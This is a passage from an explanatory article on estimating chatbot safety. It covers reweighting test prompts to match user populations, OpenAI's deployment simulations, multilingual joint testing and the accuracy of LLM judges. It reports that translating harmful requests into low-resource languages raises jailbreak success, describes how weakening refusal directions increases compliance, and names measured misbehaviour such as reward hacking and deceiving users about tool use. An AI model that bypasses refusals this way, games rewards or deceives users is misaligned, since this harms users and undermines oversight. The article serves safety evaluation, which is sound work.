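with $J$ defined as before. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) credits the method to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who described it in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift* (2000). Shimodaira used the weights to fit a prediction model for a new population. Using them to average test results is simpler, since the chatbot itself stays as it is.

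In a made-up example, a chatbot responds harmfully to 1% of routine requests and to 20% of requests from people in crisis. In the source population, 5% of requests come from people in crisis, so the harm rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. In the target population, 20% do, and the harm rate is 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 20% = 4.8%. A tester who has 1,000 prompts in the source mix can get from one figure to the other like this:

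| | Routine requests | Crisis requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmful responses expected | 9.5 | 10 | 19.5 (1.95%) |
| Weight | 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84 | 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 | |
| Prompts after weighting | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmful responses after weighting | 8 | 40 | 48 (4.8%) |

The new estimate is right on average but less certain, because a fifth of it now depends on 50 prompts. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted prompts that would be as informative:

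$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{950 \times 0.842^2 + 50 \times 4^2} \approx 679$$

Even this estimate is too optimistic. The formula uses only the weights, as if harmful responses were equally likely at every weight, but in the example most of them are in the group with the large weight. The standard error of the 4.8% is about 1.2 percentage points, the same as for a test on about 340 prompts drawn directly from the target population.

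Testers who expect to reweight can avoid most of this loss by splitting their prompts evenly between categories. With 500 routine and 500 crisis prompts, still 1,000 in total, the standard error for the target population falls to about 0.5 points. An even spread over categories, like AILuminate's, therefore works well for reweighting, as long as someone knows the real mix of requests.

Some methods make the estimate more stable by raising the weights to a power below 1, which brings them closer together. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* describes the choice of power as a trade-off between correcting the shift and limiting the variance. A power below 1 is a poor choice for safety results if riskier requests are more common in the target population, because it gives those requests too little weight. Taking square roots of the weights in the example would raise the effective sample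 size to about 944, but the estimate would be 3.0%, far below the true 4.8%.

Real requests don't fall into just two kinds, so testers often have to estimate the weights from the text. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), a paper on coding tests, fits one statistical model to the prompts of an existing test and another to the prompts of a new one. Together, the two models give each old prompt a weight, and the weighted results predict how well a language model would do on the new test without anyone running its code. The method assumes that only the mix of prompts can change the expected score, which is true for a fixed model and a fixed grading rule.

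Weights of this kind work well only if the two sets overlap. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) reports weights for census data on different age groups, which overlapped fairly well. The largest weight was 4.7, and the effective sample size was 74% to 79% of the actual one. On the most unequal of 818 features, reweighting reduced the difference between the groups from more than half a standard deviation to 0.16–0.19. Long texts overlap much less than census forms, because hardly any message appears twice. *OTROPE* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, found that methods based on such weights performed poorly in a simulation with little overlap.

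### What the weights cannot correct

Reweighting gives the right answer only if each kind of request is as risky in the target population as in the source population. Suppose crisis requests in the target population result in harm 35% of the time. The true harm rate is then 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 35% = 7.8%, but reweighting still gives 4.8%. The tester could not detect this error from the test data, because all 1,000 prompts came from the source population. Adding more prompts from that population would narrow the margin of error around the estimate without correcting it.

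The risk could be higher because people write in a language the chatbot handles worse, or because they are more vulnerable to the same answer. It could also be higher because of how they word their crisis requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a language model to reword each harmful request in 25 ways, and the rewording could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Two populations may therefore send the same share of crisis messages but get very different answers, because one tends to hint at a crisis rather than state it directly.

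That last problem is still covariate shift, and finer categories would in principle solve it. A tester could separate direct messages from hints and weight each group, so that one broad category doesn't hide differences in risk. But every division leaves fewer prompts per category, which makes the risk in each one harder to measure. If 50 crisis prompts are split into ten groups of five, a group with a true rate of harmful responses of 20% has about a one in three chance of showing none.

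The mix of people may also not be the main problem in practice. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) used biased surveys to train programs that predict how people vote, then reweighted the surveys to match the population of interest. Reweighting noticeably improved some programs, but all of them still performed much worse than a fine-tuned language model, which suggests that the mix of respondents was not what limited their performance.

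The method also requires the test to contain every kind of request the target population makes. If a kind is missing, its $P_{\text{source}}$ is zero and its weight is undefined. For example, a text-only test has nothing to reweight for requests about pictures. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide concern images and other media, as do more than a tenth of messages in Brazil and Colombia.

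A tester can calculate limits on how much a gap of this kind matters. Suppose the test lacks 10% of the requests a population makes, and the reweighted harm rate for the other 90% is 1%. The harm rate for the whole population is then between 0.9%, if the missing requests never cause harm, and 10.9%, if they always do. The true rate is probably much closer to 0.9%, but that is a judgement about pictures, and the text results don't support it.

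### Why rare requests dominate safety results

In the worked example, crisis requests are 5% of the source population's messages and account for just over half of its harmful responses. In the target population, they are 20% of messages and account for 83% of harmful responses. This pattern is typical in safety because a good chatbot rarely responds harmfully to ordinary requests, so its harm rate depends mainly on how often people make the few kinds of request it handles badly.

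Actual shares are far below 5%. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, a random sample of 1,000 messages will most likely contain none, and a tester needs about 100,000 to find 50. Developers therefore collect difficult cases on purpose. OpenAI's test on self-harm and suicide has more than 1,000 conversations, selected because they were likely to draw bad responses. In October 2025 its new model met the company's standard in 91% of them. OpenAI says that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 0.05% would not give a valid harm rate for ChatGPT.

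Even the size of an improvement can differ between difficult test cases and real use. On OpenAI's test of mental health emergencies, the share of responses that fell short of the standard dropped from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65%. A tester who assumed the 89% reduction would carry over to real traffic would have expected about a third as many bad responses as OpenAI estimated.

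Most safety benchmarks, including AILuminate, use prompts that were not sampled from users' requests. Testers write the prompts, generate them with a language model, or keep the ones on which earlier models failed. If testers knew how often Kenyans ask about each of AILuminate's 12 hazard categories, they could weight the categories to match. But the prompts within each category would still be whatever the contractors thought of, and ordinary requests, which make up nearly all of a chatbot's traffic, would still be missing. The $P_{\text{source}}$ of such a test is only a list of prompts, so dividing by it corrects little more than the proportions of the categories.

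### Testing on real conversations

Developers can avoid weights by testing a new model on requests that people have actually made. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers cut off recent ChatGPT conversations after a randomly chosen user message and have the unreleased model write the next response. Another model checks each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools. The share of bad responses is the forecast of the rate after release. After release, the researchers repeat the check on the model's real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

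The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The researchers also compared their method with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, using kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half. Their method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of these cases. The usual test was right in 54%, hardly better than chance. Its prompts also come from real users, but OpenAI had selected them because earlier models failed on them. The comparison suggests that a representative mix of requests predicted these changes better than a collection of hard ones.

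The method did less well when compared with simply assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was not more accurate overall. It did better in the 11 categories where rates had changed, and was more accurate in 8 of them. The worst error was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (scoring well in training by a trick that the designers did not intend). The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

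Williams and colleagues also separated errors due to the mix of requests from errors due to the simulation. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from the time of an earlier model, GPT-5.2, and on conversations from its own time. The model and the software were the same in both runs, so any difference in the results came from the conversations. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Most of the larger errors, including the one for calculator hacking, arose because the simulation behaved differently from the real product, for example when the model used tools. The factor of 2.5 reflects the change in conversations between two versions of one product, and the difference between two countries could be larger.

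Rare failures in small populations are hard to find even with this much data. The researchers aimed to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs in at least 0.003% of responses, or one in about 33,000. Suppose a new fault affects a tenth of a model's replies to people with signs of psychosis or mania. If those people account for 0.01% of messages, the fault would appear in 0.001% of all responses, a third of the threshold. A fault that affects one in a thousand responses in a country with 1% of the traffic would also appear in 0.001% of responses overall. To find it, the developer would have to test that country's conversations separately. To rule out a rate of 0.003% within the country with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 100,000 conversations without a single case.

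Privacy rules and technical limits also exclude some users. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' apps and any conversation with an attached file. People with something embarrassing or dangerous to discuss have a reason to use a temporary chat or opt out, so the missing conversations may well be riskier than the rest. The simulation also stops after one response, although a user might have reacted differently to the new model and changed the direction of the conversation.

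Published usage statistics have a similar gap. Before Anthropic compared countries in its January report, it removed conversations flagged as possible violations of its safety rules and traffic from VPNs (services that hide a user's location). It also excluded the Seychelles and Wyoming because much of their traffic was abusive. These choices are reasonable for a study of the economy, but a tester who used these data to weight a safety test would be using a population from which Anthropic had already removed many of the dangerous requests.

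Outside researchers can't normally run such tests, because companies keep their users' conversations private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a post by OpenAI researchers, proposes using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, instead. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than forecasts from ChatGPT's own traffic but still informative. Outsiders who use WildChat have to assume that its users resemble the product's users.

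Real traffic also can't represent people who don't use the product yet. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, reports that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. More than a billion people use it now. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in percentage terms, in Africa and Asia. Conversations from the past few months will therefore represent future users least well where its use is growing fastest.

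Current users also choose what to ask. Anthropic points out that people may avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail at, which makes its success rate look higher than it would be across all their tasks. The same could happen with safety. If a chatbot gives poor medical advice in Swahili, many Kenyans may stop asking for it, and the chatbot's Swahili traffic will then contain few medical questions and few harmful answers. Once a better version comes out, or a clinic starts to recommend the chatbot, people may ask far more medical questions than the old traffic would suggest.

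## When the same request comes in another language

Testers can isolate the effect of language by translating a set of prompts, sending every version to the same model and comparing the responses. Each language then has the same mix of requests, so a difference in the results must come from the model, the translation or the judge.

Suppose $b$ of $n$ prompts draw a harmful response only in Swahili, and $c$ only in English. The rate of harmful responses in Swahili is then higher by

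$$\frac{b - c}{n}$$

Prompts that fail in both languages cancel out when one failure rate is subtracted from the other. If $b$ and $c$, the numbers of prompts that fail in only one of the languages, are equal but large, Swahili and English speakers get harmful responses equally often, but many of them to different questions.

### The joint testing exercise

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of this kind by public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. These bodies tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and reported their results as Model A and Model B without revealing which is which.

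The English set had 699 prompts: 400 from AILuminate about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, 48 from a Japanese set about private and sensitive information, and 251 jailbreaks, which try to make a model break its rules. The teams translated the prompts, partly by machine, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. Native speakers checked the translations. This gave more than 6,000 new prompts, although some languages got only part of the set. A language model and human annotators then judged whether each response was acceptable, and the human verdict counted when they disagreed.

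On average, 85.1% of Model A's responses and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Both models tended to do slightly worse outside English, even in languages with plenty of training text, such as Mandarin and Japanese. Results in every language were within about 10% to 15% of the English result. A gap of that size can still double the share of unacceptable responses, as it would if 90% of responses were acceptable in English and 80% in Swahili.

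Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest, especially outside English. In the Japanese team's own tests, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other model 33% in Japanese and 23% in English. The Korean team found 98 cases in which a jailbreak worked only in Korean and 29 in which it worked only in English. If these cases cover both models' responses to all 251 jailbreaks, the success rate was (98 − 29)/502, or about 14 percentage points, higher in Korean, with a standard error of about 2 points.

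Jailbreaks make up 36% of the full set. If every prompt counts equally in the average, a 37-point rise in successful jailbreaks lowers a model's overall result by 13 points, about as much as the largest gaps in the exercise. The difference between Japanese and English could therefore be much smaller for people who never attempt a jailbreak than it is in the overall results.

Overall, the French and English results differed by only about 1 point, but both models did 8 to 10 points worse in French on jailbreaks and 6 to 8 points better in French on the Japanese set's requests for private information. Privacy results were generally weaker in English than in other languages. Some of the smaller differences mean little. In the Japanese team's tests, one model responded acceptably to the Japanese set's 48 prompts 91.7% of the time in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one prompt.

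Annotators attributed more than 80% of the mismatches between English and another language to real differences in what the model wrote. When asked how to deal with a neighbour who makes unlicensed firearms, a model's English answer advised avoiding contact and telling the authorities, but its Farsi answer advised talking to the neighbour. In Malay, a model sometimes refused a request and then fulfilled it anyway. In Cantonese, about as many prompts failed only in Cantonese as failed only in English, so the overall results differed little even though different prompts failed.

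Many responses were not in the language of the prompt. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. A Telugu speaker who can't read English gets little from such an answer, whether it is harmful or helpful. Other Telugu responses passed as harmless because they were unrelated to the question. They count towards the model's safety score, but they don't show that it would refuse a harmful request it understood.

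The published rates come from a single run per language, and the Farsi and Telugu results each depend on one annotator. The translations also changed some requests. In one Malay prompt, "forge" became a neutral word for "copy". The Farsi prompts were formal, although people often chat in an informal variety that is substantially different. Testing took place no later than February 2025, on models much weaker than today's, so the rates are out of date.

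### How often the LLM judge was wrong

The judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of items in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, they disagreed on 5% or less. These figures may include disagreements about whether a response counts as a refusal, since the French annotators agreed with the judge about acceptability 97% of the time. The most common cause of disagreement was a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge often accepted these responses because of the warning.

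The Japanese team published a breakdown for the 400 AILuminate prompts:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to humans | 81 (20.25%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 (10.25%) | 11 (2.75%) |
| Share of unacceptable responses that the judge caught | 51% | 37% |
| Acceptable responses that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |

The judge missed about half of the unacceptable responses from one model and nearly two thirds from the other. If a judge flags a share $s$ of harmful responses and no harmless ones, the measured rate is on average $sR$, where $R$ is the true rate. Differences in $s$ between languages can reverse a comparison. For example, if the true rate is 10% in English and 15% in Japanese, and the judge flags 90% of harmful responses in English but only 45% in Japanese, the measured rates are 9% and about 7%, so the model looks safer in Japanese.

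The judge and the humans both rated Model 2 as safer, but by different margins. Model 1 gave 2.7 times as many unacceptable responses as Model 2 according to the humans, and 3.7 times as many according to the judge. AILuminate's grades depend on such ratios, so a judge's errors in one language could change a grade.

The judge made different mistakes in different languages. In Farsi, it missed refusals unless they came at the start of a response. In Swahili, it counted more responses as refusals than the Kenyan annotators did, and it marked some safe responses as unsafe. When a model had to write a ballad about a gunslinger who protects his town with illegal ammunition, the judge accepted the English version, whose hero was called Caleb, but marked the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name, as endorsing illegal weapons.

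Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. The four Korean reviewers sometimes disagreed significantly, and the same reviewer occasionally changed a verdict on a second look. Annotators could also see which model had written a response and what the judge had decided, which may have made them agree with the judge more often. If so, the judge's true error rate is higher than measured.

### Two tests of the same small model

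Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, ran a comparison that took only about two hours on a personal computer. Gaikwad machine-translated prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered them, and another small model graded the answers. Gaikwad left out the copyright prompts because they measured ability rather than safety. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba.

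None of the 75 English responses were unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 in the other languages (9.3%). Each of the other languages had between five and eight unsafe responses. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0% to 4.9% for English and 5.5% to 19.7% for Swahili, which had eight.

Gaikwad pooled the five languages and found that the difference from English was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0013). That calculation treats the 375 responses as independent, although they answer the same 75 requests in five translations. A stricter check is to test each language separately. Five prompts drew an unsafe response in Tagalog but not in English, and none did the reverse. If language made no difference, each of these prompts would be equally likely to draw its unsafe response in either language, and all five would do so in Tagalog 1 time in 32. For Swahili and Bengali,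 with eight such prompts each, the chance is 1 in 256.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, but grading errors could still account for it. If the grader wrongly flagged about one in eleven harmless responses in the other languages and none in English, those errors alone would produce the whole difference. Gaikwad says that native speakers or a larger grading model would have to check the labels to rule out such errors.

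A much higher figure is often quoted for an older model, GPT-4. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 researchers got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of harmful requests by translating them into low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% for high-resource ones. Gaikwad considers the drop from 79% to 9.3% consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. But the two results come from different models, prompts and graders, and these differences can greatly affect the figures.

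Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested the same Llama model as Gaikwad and got a very different result for Yoruba. They translated 572 harmful prompts into 13 languages, translated the responses back into English, and had a program decide whether the model had complied or refused. The table shows the share of harmful requests with which each of three models complied, for some of the languages:

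| Model | English | German | Arabic | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.9% | 3.5% | 6.1% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 9.6% | 13.5% | 16.3% | 21.0% | 22.2% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Llama complied with 82.9% of the Yoruba requests here, but in Gaikwad's test only 7 of its 75 Yoruba responses were unsafe. Part of the reason may be that a garbled attempt to answer can count as compliance without giving anybody dangerous information. The requests also differed, and neither grader used Yoruba speakers' verdicts. The two results leave the actual risk to a Yoruba speaker very uncertain.

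The table also shows that the models' ranking can change with the language. Llama complied less often than Qwen in English, German, Arabic and Thai, but more often in Japanese, Korean and Yoruba. A company that picked Llama over Qwen because of its English result would have the less cautious model for users writing in Japanese.

### Why refusals weaken outside English

A common explanation is that developers mostly use English examples to teach models to refuse. The evidence for this is partly indirect. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications from language technology conferences and workshops. Safety papers that covered only English outnumbered those that covered other languages by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Even Mandarin, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Test sets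 that cover other languages mostly cover widely used ones. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, found that about 90% of the test sets they reviewed include a language from the best-resourced class, and 8% include one from the least-resourced.

Experiments that change a model's training are better evidence. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a safety filter trained on harmful prompts in nine languages for use in Southeast Asia. It blocked such prompts at a 48% higher rate than LlamaGuard, an English-centred filter. They also cite a study in which safety-trained models became less safe after further training on a new language, even though the new data were all harmless. A company that tunes a chatbot to a local language or dialect therefore can't assume that the new version is as safe as the original, even in English.

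A model must also understand a request to recognise that the request is harmful. Poor understanding can raise the harm rate, because the model misses the danger, or lower it, because the answer is useless. As a model becomes more fluent in Telugu, fewer of its answers will be harmless only because they are useless, and its harm rate will rise unless it also gets better at refusing. The amount of training text does not fully explain the differences between languages. All three models in the table complied more often in Japanese and Korean than in Thai, although Thai has less text available.

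Models can also comply with harmful requests that they seem to understand. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, report a case in which a Mistral model complied with a harmful request and answered in coherent, grammatical Swahili. They conclude that the model understood the request but that this did not trigger a refusal.

### Whether languages share a refusal mechanism

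English safety training should help in Swahili if the model uses the same internal mechanism to refuse in both languages. As a language model processes a prompt, it represents it as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers can compare the average point for harmful prompts with the average point for harmless ones. For language $\ell$, the difference is

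$$r_\ell = \mu_\ell(\text{harmful}) - \mu_\ell(\text{harmless})$$

This is called the refusal direction, because models tend to refuse when a prompt's representation lies far enough along it.

Wang and colleagues found that these directions are nearly parallel across their 14 languages. When they added the English direction to Gemma's internal representations, the model stopped complying with harmful requests in most languages, and its compliance in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%. Weakening the direction made the models comply more often in every language.

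If the mechanism is shared, something else must explain why the models comply more often outside English. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages. They measured the separation with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are well separated and near 0 when they overlap. Llama's score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba.

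This is consistent with the gap between English and the other languages but doesn't explain the differences among those languages. German had the lowest score of the five (0.22), yet Llama complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German. Yoruba had the second-highest score (0.32), yet Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful requests that lie close together but are poorly separated from harmless ones. If so, the score is a poor predictor of how often a model will refuse.

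Oppong and colleagues studied Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, and argue against a universal mechanism. They measured how much of the English refusal direction is present in another language:

$$\text{share retained} = 100 \times \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

At 100%, a harmful request moves the model as far along the English refusal direction as it would in English. At 0%, it doesn't move the model along it at all, and a negative value means that it moves the model the opposite way. These are the results for literal translations:

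| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. Native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili, which suggests that the measure is somewhat related to behaviour. The result hardly changed when the researchers rewrote the prompts for the local culture (27.7% for Swahili in Llama), so literal translation doesn't seem to be the main cause of the low figures.

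The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Before calculating each language's refusal direction, Wang and colleagues removed the harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. Oppong and colleagues describe no such step, and their averages appear to include all harmful prompts. Both results could therefore be right, because models may refuse in much the same way in every language even if harmful requests in Hausa or Twi rarely trigger a refusal. The studies also share no African language. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, in which a model refuses reliably, and they don't count Yoruba as one for Llama or Qwen.

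Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational because they measured the models' internal representations without changing them. Models of this size get no explicit safety training in African languages, so the low figures may reflect missing training rather than a barrier between languages. The models also break Amharic words into many small pieces, which may distort the measurements. The results given here from both studies come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may share more between languages.

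### What developers report by language

Yong and colleagues found in May 2025 that 20 of 24 leading models with published system reports supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Developers have since added languages to some tests. The test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers seven languages. These include English, French, Korean and Mandarin from the joint exercise, but not Cantonese, Farsi, Japanese, Malay, Swahili or Telugu.

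An average over several languages can hide a serious weakness in one. Fable 5.1's harmless rate of 99.53% on claude.ai means that 0.47% of its responses were harmful. If the seven languages had equal numbers of prompts, that average could come from a harmful rate of 0.47% in every language, or 3.3% in one and zero in the rest.

Yong and colleagues therefore recommend that testers also report the result for the worst language. Their example uses models from 2022 and 2023, scored for harmlessness in up to ten languages. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2), but its worst score was lower (62.6 against 70.1). Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69.3 but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

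The worst result is partly due to chance, however, especially when there are many languages and few prompts. Suppose a model's true rate of unsafe responses is 9.3% in each of five languages, and testers use 75 prompts per language, as Gaikwad did. The highest of the five measured rates will still be about 13% on average. Retesting the worst-scoring language with new prompts would show whether the weakness is real.

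## Telling an unsafe model from a harder or faulty test

Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe responses to 5% of a test's prompts in English and 18% in Swahili. The chatbot may be less safe in Swahili. But translation may also have made the prompts harder to refuse, the judge may be less accurate in Swahili, or the testers may have counted unsafe responses differently in the two languages. The two percentages alone don't show which explanation is right.

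### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must be a sound estimate of its probability (measurement validity).

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the lack of coherence with a study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two ways to attack the chatbot Llama 2. The study reported that Huang and colleagues' method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. However, the new method drew 392 responses to each request and succeeded if the most harmful-looking one was unsafe, while the older method drew only one response. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of answering a request harmfully, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent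 160 requests to a smaller version of Llama 2 without any attack, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful.

Testers can make the same mistake with languages. A prompt that draws an unsafe response 5% of the time has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten tries. A team that tries each prompt once in English and ten times in Swahili, and counts any unsafe response as a failure, will find a large difference even if the chatbot behaves identically in both.

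Poorly chosen prompts can make a safety test inaccurate. Chu and colleagues wrote ten prompts about political activities and reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the prompts with OpenAI's policy at the time and found that complying with one would clearly break the policy and complying with two clearly would not. The other seven were borderline, often because they only asked whether the chatbot was able to do something.

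The judge can also distort the result, and not only by missing harmful responses. If it flags a share $s$ of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the measured rate is on average

$$sR + f(1 - R)$$

A judge can be equally accurate in two languages and still make the chatbot look less safe in one of them. Suppose the true rate is 50% in both languages, and the judge classifies 80% of responses correctly in each. If $s$ is 0.76 and $f$ is 0.16 in one language, the measured rate is 46%. If $s$ is 0.90 and $f$ is 0.30 in the other, it is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues use these rates for two systems in the same language, but the same arithmetic applies to one system in two languages.

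Using the same procedure everywhere doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. To compare toxic speech in English and French in Canada, for example, Chouldechova and colleagues would use one definition but measure it differently in each language. They also warn against comparing kinds of harm without checking that the prompts are equally difficult, which is like comparing scores on a beginner's test in one subject with scores on a graduate test in another. Translation can create the same problem by making a prompt harder or easier to handle safely.

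### Separating the chatbot from the prompt

Educational testing has a standard way to tell a weak pupil from a hard exam. Item response theory uses everybody's answers to estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, apply it to safety. The test-takers are chatbots, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability that chatbot $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

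$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\bigr)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for $z = 0$ and 0.95 for $z = 3$.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | How robustly safe the chatbot is in English |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | How much safer (or, if negative, less safe) this chatbot is in the other language |
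| $\beta_i$ | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | Difficulty that the language adds to every prompt, for every chatbot |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | Further difficulty that this prompt has in this language, for every chatbot |
| $\alpha_i$ | How sharply the prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones |

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero. A nonzero $\tau$ is a case of *differential item functioning*, meaning that a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. For example, a maths problem about cricket scores may be harder for American pupils than for equally able Indian pupils.

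Take a chatbot with $\theta = 2$ and a prompt with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1$. In English, the probability of a safe response is $\sigma(3)$, or 0.95. Suppose it falls to $\sigma(1.5)$, or 0.82, in another language. The chatbot may be weaker in that language ($\delta = -1.5$), or the prompt may be harder ($\gamma + \tau = 1.5$). Both explanations give the same probability.

Results for other prompts and chatbots can help distinguish between three explanations of the drop. In the table, this chatbot is chatbot 1 and this prompt is prompt A. The table also includes a harder prompt B ($\beta = 0$) and a less robust chatbot 2 ($\theta = 1$), with $\alpha = 1$ throughout. It gives the probability of a safe response in English and under each explanation.

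| | Chatbot 1, prompt A | Chatbot 1, prompt B | Chatbot 2, prompt A | Chatbot 2, prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Chatbot 1 is weaker in the other language ($\delta = -1.5$) | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Prompt A is harder there ($\tau = 1.5$) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Every prompt is harder there ($\gamma = 1.5$) | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

If chatbot 1 is weaker, it does worse on both prompts, while chatbot 2 does as well as before. If prompt A is harder, both chatbots do worse on prompt A but not on prompt B.

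Test results can't separate some explanations. If every chatbot were weaker in Swahili by the same amount, the results would be the same as if Swahili made every prompt harder, and the distinction would make no difference to a Swahili speaker.

There is a similar ambiguity between $\gamma$ and $\tau$. Adding 0.5 to $\gamma$ for Swahili and subtracting 0.5 from $\tau$ for every Swahili prompt changes none of the probabilities. To fix the scale, Zhang and colleagues needed *anchors*, which are prompts for which $\tau$ is about zero in every language. They excluded prompts that drew safe responses less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, because these reveal little about differences between chatbots. For each remaining prompt, they calculated a statistic that measures how differently the prompt behaves in English and in each of the nine other languages, then averaged the nine values. They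 used the 40 prompts with the lowest averages as anchors.

If the anchors are on average 1.0 harder in Swahili than in English, then $\gamma$ for Swahili is 1.0. If another prompt is 2.5 harder in Swahili, its $\tau$ is the remaining 1.5. The method also assumes that most of the 275 non-anchor prompts have a $\tau$ near zero, but a few may have a large one.

### What 1.9 million responses showed

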